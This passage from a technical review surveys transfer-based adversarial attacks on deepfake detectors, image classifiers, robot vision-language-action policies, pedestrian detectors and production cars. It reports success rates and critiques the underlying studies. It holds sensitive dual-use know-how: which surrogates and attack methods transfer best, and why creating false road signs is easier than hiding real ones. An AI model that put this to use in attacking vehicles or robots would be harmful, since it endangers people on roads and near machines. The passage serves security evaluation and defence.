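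Each of the 60 detectors comes from a single training run, so the study can't show how much results would vary between training runs of the same detector. Many of the detectors were also mediocre outside the type of deepfake they had learned. On the full mixture, their average AUC was 75.3%, compared with 50% for guessing. The attacks may therefore have overturned some answers that were only narrowly correct.

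### Average surrogates and the best surrogate

The success rate averaged 7.21% for AutoAttack and 19.52% for CW-EOT across all 3,540 pairs, so an attacker who picked a surrogate detector at random would usually fail.

Mamede and colleagues also calculated what they call an oracle, which counts an image as a success if the altered version from any permitted surrogate fools the target. The strict version excludes surrogates that have the target's architecture or whose training data include all of the target's deepfakes. The table shows averages over the 60 targets.

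| How the attacker gets the altered image | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one surrogate, averaged over all of them | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| From the best surrogate for each image, strict version | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| From the best surrogate for each image, any other detector | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The 64.48% is an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve with these altered images and the permitted surrogates. To reach it, the attacker would have to know in advance which version of each image will fool the target, or try them all and see the results. A different attack or a larger collection of surrogates could do better.

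The oracle also has many attempts at each image. Under the strict rules, a target trained on one type of deepfake has 30 permitted surrogates, and a target trained on all types has 40. With two attacks per surrogate, there are 60 or 80 altered versions of every image. If 60 attempts were independent and each succeeded 2% of the time, at least one would succeed on 70% of the images. The real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows how surrogates that are each rather poor can together produce a high oracle score.

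The more relevant figure depends on what the attacker can do. An attacker who can send dozens of versions of a file to an online service and see the results can get close to the oracle figure. An attacker who leaves one printed patch by a road must use the same version on every passing vehicle, so their chances are closer to the average for one surrogate, or somewhat better if they have reason to think the surrogate resembles the target.

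Even the strict oracle allows surrogates with the same kind of pretraining as the target, and pretraining was the most important shared property under CW-EOT. A target whose pretraining data were also private might do better than 64.48% suggests.

An attacker usually can't tell beforehand whether a surrogate will work, because the cosine in the formula depends on the target's gradient, which a black-box attacker lacks. Mamede and colleagues also found no type of detector that was reliably the better surrogate. For example, attacks from transformers to convolutional networks did not differ significantly from attacks in the opposite direction, although the estimate for CW-EOT was too imprecise to rule out a difference of several points.

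When the target's maker tests it with one surrogate, a low attack success rate may only mean that the surrogate was a poor match. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that complete testing may be infeasible if it requires finding every region of adversarial examples that the target shares with any possible surrogate. Testing with several dissimilar surrogates reduces the risk of a misleading result but can't remove it.

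### Why benchmarks disagree

Researchers disagree about how common transfer is, partly because they measure different things. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023) argued that earlier work had overestimated transfer by testing mostly on convolutional networks. They tested 12 attacks, with a perturbation budget of 16/255, on 18 target models, including transformers, spiking networks (whose neurons send separate pulses) and dynamic networks (which look at selected parts of an image in turn).

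Success rates varied widely between targets. PGD attacks computed on the convolutional network ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 49.0% of the time, but fooled the transformer ViT-B/16 only 2.3% of the time. SGM, a stronger attack that makes more use of the gradient flowing through a network's shortcut connections, raised these rates to 84.6% and 13.4%. These rates are the share of images that fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, and then also fooled the target.

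Yu and colleagues proposed three new measures, one of which counts an attack as successful only if the same altered image fools all 18 models. By this measure, the best combination of surrogate model and attack succeeded on 5.56% of images, and most combinations succeeded on less than 1%. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that no single adversarial example transfers to all popular models, which is hard to reconcile with the 5.56%.

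This measure would be low even if transfer were common. If an image had an independent 80% chance of fooling each of 17 other models, it would fool all of them only 2% of the time. Another of the three measures counts how many of the 18 models an image fools. The combination that scored 5.56% on the first measure fooled 9.4 models on average, or just over half. This count includes the surrogate, because the separate success rates add up to about 9.4 only if the surrogate is counted.

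For a city with vehicles from several makers, the number of models that fail is the more useful of the two measures, because an attacker can do serious harm without fooling every network on the road.

Yu and colleagues show that which attack transfers best depends on the target model. An attack called IR transferred better than one called MI from convolutional networks to other convolutional networks and to transformers, but worse to spiking and dynamic networks. Researchers who test only one family of targets can therefore misjudge which attack is most dangerous.

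As in the tests on CLIP encoders, the choice of attack alone has a large effect. In their 2026 review, Wang and colleagues ran many attacks on the same ResNet-50 surrogate, with the same 1,000 images and budget of 16/255. The table shows the success rates of three of these attacks on four targets. I-FGSM is essentially PGD without the random start, MI-FGSM adds momentum so earlier gradients keep influencing the direction, and GRA is a more recent method.

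| Attack | VGG-16 (convolutional) | Inception-v3 (convolutional) | ViT (transformer) | Swin (transformer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% |
| GRA | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% |

GRA fooled ViT on almost half of the images, but a researcher who tested only I-FGSM might conclude that ViT is nearly safe from attacks made with this surrogate. Earlier studies found low transfer rates between convolutional networks and transformers, evidently in part because they used weak attacks.

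Wang and colleagues found that some newer attacks fail to beat established baselines under equal conditions, and suggest that the original studies may have made unfair comparisons. AI-FGTM, VA-I-FGSM and I-FGS²M had average success rates between 31.4% and 36.3% across all the models and defences tested, compared with 38.3% for MI-FGSM, which is older and simpler.

These rates also have a different denominator from those of Yu and colleagues. Wang and colleagues count every altered image that the target mislabels, even if it also mislabelled the original. This probably explains why the rates for one target, an adversarially trained network, varied less between attacks than those for the other targets. It mislabelled 39.7% of images altered by the weakest of the three attacks in the table and 49.7% of those altered by the strongest. Many of these errors are probably mistakes that the network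 also makes on unaltered photographs.

The success of targeted attacks also depends on the method. Yu and colleagues found success rates near zero for most models. Springer and colleagues averaged about 13% on their eight convolutional targets with an ordinary surrogate and a standard loss, and 43% with the same surrogate and a better loss. Both tests used the same surrogate and targets, so the lower figure reflected the attack rather than differences between the networks. Switching to the slightly robust surrogate then raised the average to 73%.

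## Experiments on robot policies that share a vision encoder

Tests on image classifiers and captioning models only show whether a network's output changes. A robot acts on each output, and its next camera image shows the result, so later steps can correct an early error or make it worse. Several groups have tested adversarial patches on VLAs in this closed loop, and many of the policies they attacked were built from the same public checkpoint.

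### From camera image to arm movement

OpenVLA and related models repeat the same cycle until the task ends. The camera image passes through the vision encoder (DINOv2 and SigLIP together in OpenVLA), the projector, the language model and the action head. The robot then moves, and the camera takes the next picture.

*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (Pang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the policies OpenVLA and UniVLA to the same public vision-language model, Prismatic-7B. OpenVLA-OFT starts from OpenVLA and uses a better fine-tuning recipe. The policies π0 and π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, belong to a different family.

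| Policy | Starting point | What its perception has in common with OpenVLA's |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA | Starts from OpenVLA's own weights |
| UniVLA | Prismatic-7B | Starts from the same weights as OpenVLA |
| π0.5 | PaliGemma-3B | Has a SigLIP-type encoder, but no DINOv2 |
| π0 | A different backbone | Differs in backbone, training data and training method |

A common starting point doesn't mean that the encoders are still identical, since fine-tuning can change them.

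### The LIBERO benchmark

Nearly all of the measurements come from LIBERO, a simulator in which a robot arm follows written instructions to handle objects. LIBERO has four test suites of ten tasks each. The Spatial suite varies where objects are, the Object suite varies which objects appear, the Goal suite varies what the robot has to achieve, and the Long suite has tasks with many steps. The usual measure is the task success rate, which reflects the result of a whole attempt, so there is no need to convert errors in single frames into a decision.

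Lu and colleagues ran each task ten times, for a total of 100 trials per suite. If the true success rate is 50%, the measured rate has a typical random error of five percentage points. Other groups ran 500 trials per suite, which reduces the error to about two points.

The researchers draw the patch directly into the simulated camera images, usually covering about 5% of each one. Some policies also use a wrist camera, and Pang and colleagues computed a separate patch for that view, so a single printed sheet could not serve as both patches.

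Any patch does some harm just by hiding part of the scene. When Lu and colleagues placed a patch of random noise where it did not cover the objects, OpenVLA's average success rate fell only from 76.5% to 71.7%. When Pang and colleagues placed noise patches at random, it fell from 68.75% to 48.98%. Researchers should therefore compare an attack with a noise patch under the same conditions, as well as with a clean image.

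### What the patches are designed to do

The earliest patch attacks on VLAs, which Taowen Wang and others published in 2024, optimize the patch for its effect on the robot's movements. UADA pushes the predicted movement as far as possible from the correct one, UPA disturbs the direction in which the arm moves, and TMA forces the policy to output movements the attacker has chosen. The attacker needs gradients through the whole policy to compute any of these patches.

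Later attacks mostly target the encoder's features. *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the embedding disruption patch attack (EDPA). It moves the features of each image square away from their original values and changes how closely they match the words of the instruction. The attacker needs the weights of the target's encoder, but not those of its language model or action head.

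Lu and colleagues' attack, UPA-RFAS, also displaces the features. In addition, it is designed to draw the language model's attention to the patch and to make the patch's features resemble phrases such as "pick up" or "left". Adversarially training an entire VLA would take too much computation, so the attack imitates a slightly robust surrogate by first adding faint noise that weakens the patch, then improving the patch on the noisy images.

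Most of these additions made little difference. In a test on OpenVLA-OFT, the policy's success rate was 61.5% under the full attack. Removing the attention part, the phrase part or the imitation of a robust surrogate raised it by 0.75 to 2 points, which could be due to chance. Removing the feature displacement raised it to 85.75%.

The fourth attack, *VLA-Hijack* (Fu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is designed around the robot's appearance in the image. It suppresses the encoder's features for the real arm and makes the patch's features resemble those of an arm.

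### Attacks with the target's own encoder

Xu and colleagues call EDPA "model-agnostic", meaning that the same procedure works without knowledge of the policy beyond its encoder. They computed new patches for each policy they attacked, so their main results don't measure transfer between models. The results do show what an attacker can achieve with access to only the exact encoder, as when a robot maker uses a public encoder and leaves it frozen.

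The table converts their failure rates into task success rates and averages them over the four suites.

| Policy | No patch | Noise patch | EDPA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 74.7% | 53.3% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.2% | 85.7% | 35.2% |
| π0 | 85.4% | 80.6% | 53.9% |

OpenVLA failed every task, although the attack never used its language model. The other two policies did better, and Xu and colleagues suggest that these policies benefited from having a second camera. This is plausible, but the policies also differ in training and in how they produce actions, so the comparison can't isolate the camera's effect.

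### From one task to another

Robots in a fleet may run the same policy but do different jobs. Wang, Xu and Li (2026), in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*, computed patches on the Spatial suite alone and then tested them on all four suites. With OpenVLA, the robot's task made almost no difference. Each of the seven optimised attacks, including VLA-Hijack, UPA-RFAS, EDPA and the earlier action-based patches, left OpenVLA with a success rate of 10% or less on every suite.

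The results for π0 varied much more. The patches for π0 appear to have come from π0 itself, so the table shows transfer between tasks, not between model families.

| Patch computed on the Spatial suite | Spatial | Goal | Object | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 93% | 95% | 85% |
| VLA-Hijack | 12% | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| UPA-RFAS | 53% | 85% | 97% | 70% |
| EDPA | 72% | 94% | 95% | 65% |

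UPA-RFAS and EDPA had little or no effect on the Goal and Object suites, but they still lowered the policy's score on the Long suite by 15 and 20 points, respectively. Both attacks were also fairly weak on the suite used to compute them, so they had less effect to transfer.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest that EDPA patches for π0 depend heavily on the task. Their patches, apparently computed separately for each suite, reduced π0's success rate to 60.5% on Object and 55.7% on Goal. The patch from the Spatial suite left both rates at about 95%. The two groups may have used different versions of π0, but they reported similar success rates under attack on the Spatial suite itself (70.2% and 72%).

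OpenVLA's developers provide a separately fine-tuned version for each suite, so a new suite usually also means new weights. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, describe a single π0 for all four suites. If Wang, Xu and Li used these public OpenVLA versions, the model's near-zero rates show that patches transfer across both tasks and fine-tuned versions.

### Between fine-tuned versions of one model

Lu and colleagues tested a larger version change, from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT. One target was an OpenVLA-OFT model that its developers had fine-tuned on all four suites. The other four targets were each fine-tuned on one suite.

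One surrogate was an OpenVLA model fine-tuned on the Long suite, and the other was the general OpenVLA-7B model with images from BridgeData V2, which has more than 60,000 recordings of real robots. The table gives average task success rates. The strongest earlier patch is whichever of six action-based attacks left the lowest average.

| Surrogate | Target | No patch | Strongest earlier patch | UPA-RFAS |
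|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Long suite | Joint OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | 41.25% | 5.75% |
| OpenVLA, Long suite | Separate OpenVLA-OFT models | 97.00% | 60.75% | 43.50% |
| OpenVLA-7B, real-robot data | Joint OpenVLA-OFT | 98.25% | 65.00% | 40.25% |
| OpenVLA-7B, real-robot data | Separate OpenVLA-OFT models | 97.00% | 84.50% | 61.50% |

Lu and colleagues use the label "physical" in the last two rows to describe the surrogate's training data. The 40.25% still comes from targets performing LIBERO tasks in the simulator, not from real robots, and the targets' success rates without a patch are identical in both settings.

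The smoothing and mechanical redundancy of a real robot therefore can't explain why the attack was weaker in the "physical" setting, although Lu and colleagues suggest they do. Their other suggestion, that clutter and motion blur in the real recordings made the patch harder to optimise, could still be right.

But Pang and colleagues found that the source of the images hardly mattered. They computed patches on one surrogate, and OpenVLA's success rate was 33.2% when they used LIBERO images and 32.9% when they used BridgeData images. Lu and colleagues changed the surrogate's weights along with the images, so their result may have arisen because the surrogate fine-tuned on LIBERO was a closer match for targets that were also fine-tuned on LIBERO.

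The separate models averaged 43.5%, but results differed widely between suites. The target fine-tuned on the Long suite, as the surrogate was, succeeded in only 3% of trials. The other three succeeded in 43% to 66% of trials, with an average of 57%. For an attacker who doesn't know which tasks a robot has learned, the 57% average is more informative.

The joint model was more vulnerable than the separate models to attacks made with either surrogate. For the Long-suite surrogate, this might be because the joint model had also learned those tasks. But the general OpenVLA-7B surrogate had no such overlap with LIBERO, and the gap was still about 21 points. This is a drawback for fleet operators, who would probably prefer a single policy for all jobs.

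VLA-Hijack transferred even more widely. Fu and colleagues computed it on the OpenVLA version for the Spatial suite and tested it on the other three OpenVLA versions, four versions of UniVLA and four of CronusVLA, a policy that uses several successive frames. The table again gives average task success rates, converted from failure rates.

| Patch | Other OpenVLA versions | UniVLA | CronusVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
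| None | 71% | 95% | 92% |
| Random noise | 66% | 93% | 90% |
| UADA, strongest version | 4% | 82% | 87% |
| VLA-Hijack | 0% | 26% | 79% |

UADA, which targets the robot's movements, worked almost as well as VLA-Hijack on other versions of OpenVLA but did much less harm to UniVLA. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the action head. OpenVLA and UniVLA represent movements differently, so a patch tailored to one representation doesn't carry over to the other. A patch that disrupts the visual features avoids this problem.

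Both policies in the UniVLA experiment started from Prismatic-7B. Fu and colleagues present the results as transfer across architectures, but the results are better evidence of what happens when two developers build on the same checkpoint. They don't show that VLA-Hijack transfers between separately trained encoders.

The average for UniVLA also combines very different results. The version for the Object suite failed every trial, while the version for the Goal suite still succeeded in 75%. But a patch computed on the Object version of UniVLA reduced the Goal version's success rate to 22%. A robot maker who tested only the first patch could have concluded that the Goal version was fairly safe.

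### From the public parent model to the robot

A company may keep its robot policy private but disclose which public model it started from, or outsiders may be able to guess. Pang and colleagues studied an attacker who has access only to that public model. Their adversarial patch disrupts the projector's output vectors. It also suppresses information deeper in the language model about the objects and positions that the instruction mentions.

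The patch computed on Prismatic-7B reduced UniVLA's average success rate from 93.08% to 45.95%, while random noise reduced it to 67.55%. Pang and colleagues also attacked OpenVLA with patches from three public models to see which shared parts matter. OpenVLA succeeded in 68.75% of trials without a patch.

| Model used to compute the patch | What it shares with OpenVLA | OpenVLA's success rate |
|---|---|---|
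| None (random noise) | – | 48.98% |
| PaliGemma-3B | A SigLIP-type encoder, but a different language model | 48.73% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | The Llama 2 language model, but a different encoder | 43.78% |
| Prismatic-7B | The starting weights of both encoders and the language model | 33.20% |

Only the true parent model produced a strong attack on OpenVLA. Sharing the language model helped a little, and a related encoder on its own didn't help. The results support Pang and colleagues' conclusion that sharing the language model is not enough for strong transfer. But the results don't show that sharing the encoder is enough, because no surrogate combined OpenVLA's exact encoders with a different language model.

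Covering part of the image with noise lowered OpenVLA's performance by about 20 points, more than half of the total drop, and the attack lowered it by another 16. The public parent therefore gives an attacker a real advantage, but a much smaller one than the policy's own weights do.

The gap is larger for EDPA. OpenVLA failed every task when Xu and colleagues computed the attack on its own encoder, but it still succeeded in 46.2% of trials, hardly less often than with noise, when Pang and colleagues computed it on Prismatic-7B. The two groups' set-ups differ, so not all of this gap is due to the encoder. Still, fine-tuning seems to have changed OpenVLA's perception enough to make EDPA ineffective, but not the stronger attack.

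Pang and colleagues report that their patch worked best on the Spatial suite, where it lowered the success rate by 27 points more than a noise patch did, and worst on the Long suite, where the difference was eight points. They argue that spatial tasks depend more on locating an object precisely. However, the policy already failed most of the Long tasks with the noise patch, so its success rate had less room to drop. Of the successes that remained with the noise patch, the adversarial patch removed 41% on the Spatial suite and 39% on the Long suite.

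### Between model families

Patches made on OpenVLA have much less effect on π0. UPA-RFAS reduced π0's average success rate from 92% to 86% with the surrogate trained on the Long suite and to 83.5% with the surrogate trained on real-robot data. Lu and colleagues present this as evidence that their attack transfers to entirely different VLAs. But a noise patch lowered π0's success rate by about five points in Xu and colleagues' tests, so a large part of the drop may be unrelated to the patch's design.

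The newer π0.5 resisted even patches computed on PaliGemma-3B, the public model it was built from. Its success rate was 96.6% without a patch, 94.6% with noise and 93.6% with Pang and colleagues' full attack. Pang and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training changed a large fraction of PaliGemma's weights, and π0.5 generates its movements by flow matching, which starts from random movements and refines them over many steps. They think this refinement smooths out disturbances before they reach the arm.

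Results on π0 count against the second explanation. π0 also uses flow matching, yet EDPA reduced its success rate to 53.9% when Xu and colleagues used π0's own encoder, and VLA-Hijack reduced it to between 8% and 40% in tests by Wang, Xu and Li. Refining movements step by step evidently doesn't protect a policy whose features are badly wrong. The change in weights more likely explains π0.5's resistance, although nobody has tested the two explanations separately on the same policy.

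CronusVLA also resisted most of VLA-Hijack's effect, whichever surrogate Fu and colleagues used. They don't establish whether this was because of its encoder, its use of several frames or its different way of producing actions.

### Why the patches look like robot arms

Patches optimised only to cause wrong movements often look like parts of a robot arm. Fu and colleagues think this shows how VLAs work. To move a gripper to a cup, a policy needs the positions of both, and it gets the gripper's position at least partly from the camera image. If the patch produces the features of an arm, the policy may plan its movement from the wrong starting point.

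Xu and colleagues attribute the resemblance to the training data. Robot datasets are small, and most of their images come from a fixed camera with the arm always in view, so the encoder may become overly sensitive to the arm's appearance. They suggest that π0 is more robust because its training included wrist-camera images from the start.

A picture of an arm can make a robot policy fail more often, even without any optimisation. In Fu and colleagues' tests, it reduced the success rate of OpenVLA's Spatial version from 84% to 34%, while noise reduced it to 73%. The picture had little effect on UniVLA and CronusVLA, which still succeeded in about 90% of trials. Wang, Xu and Li inserted an extra robot arm, which they call a phantom robot, into the camera images. OpenVLA's success rate fell to 7% or less on every suite, and π0's fell to between 25% and 61%.

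If an inserted arm can disrupt a policy, as this second experiment suggests, a real arm of the same model on the next workbench might do so too. The experiments did not include that case.

Wang, Xu and Li also compared the encoder's features with typical features of a robot and of the background. An action-based patch created strong robot-like features where it was placed and left most of the image unchanged. VLA-Hijack instead weakened the features at the real arm's position and disturbed much of the rest of the image. Both attacks distort the policy's perception of the robot's body, so the researchers' defence compares that perception with readings from the robot's joint sensors.

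Two experiments change the attack itself. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of VLA-Hijack that suppresses the real arm, the attack lost nearly all of its effect on UniVLA. Wang, Xu and Li constrained UADA to preserve the features of the real arm. The stricter the constraint, the closer the attack's effect came to that of random noise.

This is good evidence that damage to the arm's features contributes to the failures, but it doesn't show that these features matter more than others. Preserving any large set of features limits what a patch can do, and the researchers did not repeat the test with other features, such as those of the target object. Pang and colleagues' patch transfers to two policies without aiming at the arm.

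The policies' reliance on the arm's appearance doesn't fully explain why an attack transfers between them. VLA-Hijack's arm-like patch barely worked on some versions of CronusVLA, though it should have fooled every policy if they all relied on the arm's appearance in the same way. For a patch to transfer, policies probably also need to represent the arm with similar features, which is more likely if their encoders come from the same checkpoint.

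### Tests on real robots

Only two of these five studies report trials on physical robots. Lu and colleagues ran three tasks, apparently three times each, and the robot failed every time with the patch in view. They describe this test as qualitative and do not name the policy that controlled the robot. Wang, Xu and Li used a single arm running OpenVLA. It completed a pick-and-place task in 19 of 20 trials without a patch and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. Neither study compared the adversarial patch with random noise on the same robot.

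None of the studies put one patch in front of several real robots. Fu and colleagues came closest, testing 12 policies in simulation, including the surrogate. With VLA-Hijack in view, seven of the 12 failed at least 80% of their trials, and the other five failed between 12% and 28%.

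## Road vehicles and tests on production cars

Researchers have tried the same attacks on several production cars, while none of the robot studies tried an attack on several robots. But a car has more software between the network and the brakes, so an attack that causes errors in the network's output may not change what the car does.

### From the camera image to the brakes

A patch has to get through four stages of a typical driving system:

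1. Detection. The detector scores hundreds or thousands of overlapping candidate boxes, keeps the best one for each object and discards its neighbours. As Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, point out, a patch that hides a person has to suppress every candidate box around that person, or the detector will simply use another one. A patch that creates a false object needs only one box.
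2. Tracking. The tracker can ignore a brief false detection or remember an object that disappears for a few frames.
3. Fusion. The system compares the camera's detections with other information, such as radar, lidar or a map. Lidar can still measure a pedestrian that the camera network misses, but it can't read the number on a speed limit sign.
4. Planning. The software chooses a path and a speed. An error has no effect here if the car would have done the same thing anyway, for example because it was already stopping behind another car.

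An error is most likely to reach the brakes or the steering if no later stage has independent information about the same thing. Tesla's 2018 software is an example. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) found that the software filtered out false lane detections before updating an internal map, but that all its lane information came from cameras.

### Patch transfer between detectors

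Wu and colleagues digitally placed patches over every person in a set of photographs and tested several detectors on the resulting images. They measured average precision (AP), which is 100 if a detector finds everyone without false alarms. The table shows results for two versions of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then classifies them, and two versions of YOLO, which does both in one step.

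| Patch computed on | Faster R-CNN, multi-scale | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 82.2 | 63.6 | 81.6 |
| Plain grey patch | 50.0 | 48.0 | 65.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, single-scale | 31.4 | 37.9 | 57.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, multi-scale | 23.5 | 22.6 | 40.2 |
| YOLOv2 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 31.5 | 20.0 | 17.8 |

The grey patch is the baseline, as the noise patches were in the robot tests. The YOLOv2 patch harmed all three detectors far more than the grey patch did, and it harmed the multi-scale Faster R-CNN slightly more than that detector's own patch did. The single-scale Faster R-CNN patch lowered YOLOv3's score by only eight points more than the grey patch did.

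Wu and colleagues also retrained the detectors from scratch, producing copies with the same architecture but different weights. Patches transferred well to these copies for three of the four detectors, though the paper reports that all did. The YOLOv3 patch lowered the original detector's AP by 48 points more than the grey patch did, but the retrained copy's by only 21 points more. Retraining can therefore remove more than half of a patch's effect, but a maker can't rely on it to do so.

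The patches were less effective when Wu and colleagues printed them, which they attribute mostly to the imaging process, including the camera's processing and compression. Sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against other detectors.

Later attack methods transferred better in digital tests. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *T-SEA*, computed a patch on each of eight detectors and tried it on the other seven. To keep the patch from relying on one detector's peculiarities, they randomly varied the images, the detector's internal connections and the patch during optimisation. They treated each detector's output on unaltered images as correct, so every detector started with a score of 100. A patch computed on YOLOv5 with an earlier method lowered the other seven detectors' average score to 48.3, while one computed with T-SEA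 lowered it to 19.6. Patches of random noise left scores between 63 and 82.

In the T-SEA tests, Faster R-CNN was one of the best surrogates. Its patch reduced the other detectors to an average of 10.9, compared with 40.3 for the YOLOv3 patch. Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite.

Results from 2026 also differ on whether patches transfer better in one direction than the other. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors on roadside cameras, found that a YOLOv5 patch succeeded 87.05% of the time on YOLOv2, but that YOLO patches succeeded only 3.81% to 29.90% of the time on Faster R-CNN. Patches from D-DETR, a transformer-based detector, fooled YOLO models about 74% of the time, while YOLO patches fooled D-DETR 16.19% to 61.90% of the time. The paper attributes these differences to the detectors' designs. But *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian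 Detection Models* (2026) reports strong transfer between YOLO and Faster R-CNN in both directions, so the attack method must matter as well.

Newer versions of YOLO are also vulnerable. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns on images of people and found that average precision (AP) fell by about 37% on average relative to reference patterns. For YOLOv9e, the most robust version, AP fell by 18%. Patches designed for a different task have much less effect. In *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026), patches made for image classifiers lowered YOLOv8's score only from 36.69 to 33.41. Adding image noise lowered it to 15.87, but the noise alone might account for much of that drop.

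An attacker who can change the whole image does better. In *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (2024), images altered to fool one detector lowered the scores of others by 74% to 91%.

### Driving models with vision-language encoders

Most of these patches have to be on the person they hide. A patch on a billboard is a more plausible way to reach many vehicles. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulator, using three models that describe the road scene and recommend an action. In one scenario, a patch on a bus shelter was meant to make the model recommend driving on while a pedestrian was crossing. The table shows how often the patch succeeded.

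| Patch computed on | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The transferred patches did nearly as well as those computed on the target. Fernandez and colleagues conclude that a shared type of vision encoder is the main reason, because transfer was strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD, which they class as CLIP-based. They think OmniDrive's different encoder partly protects it from transferred patches.

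Their figures don't support this. They define the transfer rate as a patch's success on the target divided by its success on the model used to compute it. For the LeapVAD patch on OmniDrive, that is 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but they report 0.85, which comes from dividing by OmniDrive's 84.4 instead. They make the same error in their second scenario, on a highway. With the correct value, OmniDrive's average incoming transfer rate is 0.89, the highest of the three models rather than the lowest. They also list LeapVAD's encoder as Qwen-VL, not CLIP, so Dolphins and LeapVAD do not have the same downloaded encoder.

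Each percentage comes from five simulated drives with 8 to 12 frames each, so differences of a few points mean little. Fernandez and colleagues also recorded drives without a patch but do not report how often the models recommended the unsafe action on those drives. The patches' effect is therefore unknown and could be much smaller than the table suggests.

*Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) likewise reports that one attack method caused wrong driving commands in several models.

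### Attacks computed on a car's own network

Tencent Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, had access to the software of a Tesla Model S and could feed images to the car's networks and read the results. It computed its attacks on the car itself, so the attacks did not have to transfer from another model.

One target was the automatic wipers, which used a camera and a separate neural network to detect rain. A barely visible change to the image raised the network's rain score from 0.0113 to 0.8204, and the wipers started. The researchers then triggered the wipers by showing a pattern on a screen in front of the car. In a statement quoted by Electrek, Tesla replied that this was neither a realistic situation nor a safety problem.

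The lane tests were more serious. A single large network handled lane detection and most of the car's other vision tasks. Tencent Keen Security Lab hid a lane line from the car with patches on the road, but thought a driver would notice them. Creating a false lane was easier. When the lab placed a few small stickers at an intersection, the car mistook them for a continuation of its lane and steered towards the oncoming lane.

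Tesla called this attack unrealistic because a driver can easily override Autopilot, according to MIT Technology Review. That objection depends on an attentive driver, so it would not apply to a driverless taxi. The researchers tested only one car, but any other car with the same networks and cameras would probably have made the same mistake at that intersection.

### Academic attacks on production cars

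*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed limit signs, made without knowledge of the car's network, consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving conditions.

A much broader test found that such successes are uncommon. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from leading brands in the US, and labels them C1 to C4 to protect the makers. It used three published attacks designed to hide signs: RP₂, Eykholt and colleagues' sticker attack, and two later ones, SIB and FTE. The researchers computed each attack on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN, printed it, and drove each car past the sign three times. An attack counted as successful if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

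| Car | Sign | Does the car remember a detected sign? | Attack set-ups that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | No | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | Yes | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | Yes | 0 of 6 |

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, RP₂ from Faster R-CNN and SIB from YOLOv5, but both hid the stop sign from C2 on all three runs. No attack fooled more than one car model. The researchers reported both successful attacks to the manufacturer.

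Success on academic models was a poor guide to success on these cars. In the original papers, RP₂ transferred 18.9% of the time and FTE 89.8%, yet RP₂ fooled C2 every time with one surrogate and FTE fooled no car. The researchers had to rebuild all three attacks because nobody had published the code, but their versions did about as well as the originals on known networks, or better, so poor copies are unlikely to be the reason.

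With only three runs per combination, some attacks that scored zero may still work occasionally. An attack that works half the time would fail all three runs in one test out of eight.

The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with sign recognition sold in the US in 2023. The true share is probably lower. To keep the cars anonymous, they added up the sales of five brands, one of which they did not test, and they counted every model each brand sold, although two models from one brand may use different cameras or software.

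### How remembering a sign changes the outcome

The researchers suggest that the cars' memory of signs is a major reason for the low success rate. To test this, they showed each parked car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. C2, C3 and C4 still responded as if the sign were there. An ordinary tracker typically drops an object at most three seconds after it disappears from view.

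As noted earlier, hiding a sign from such a car requires success at every moment when the car could store it, but creating a false sign requires only one success. If a car has m such moments and the attack succeeds with probability p at each, independently of the others, the chances of success are:

hiding a sign: pᵐ

creating a false sign: 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If p is 50% and there are five moments, the attacker hides a real sign on 3.1% of passes but creates a false one on 96.9%.

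The researchers applied a version of this formula, in which p varies with distance, to attacks they had printed and measured outdoors from up to 30 metres away. They averaged the results over several driving speeds and memory times. The table compares the average success rate per frame with the estimated chance of hiding the sign for the whole approach. The figures for transferred attacks are averages over six target models.

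| Attack | Known network, per frame | Known network, whole approach | Transferred, per frame | Transferred, whole approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
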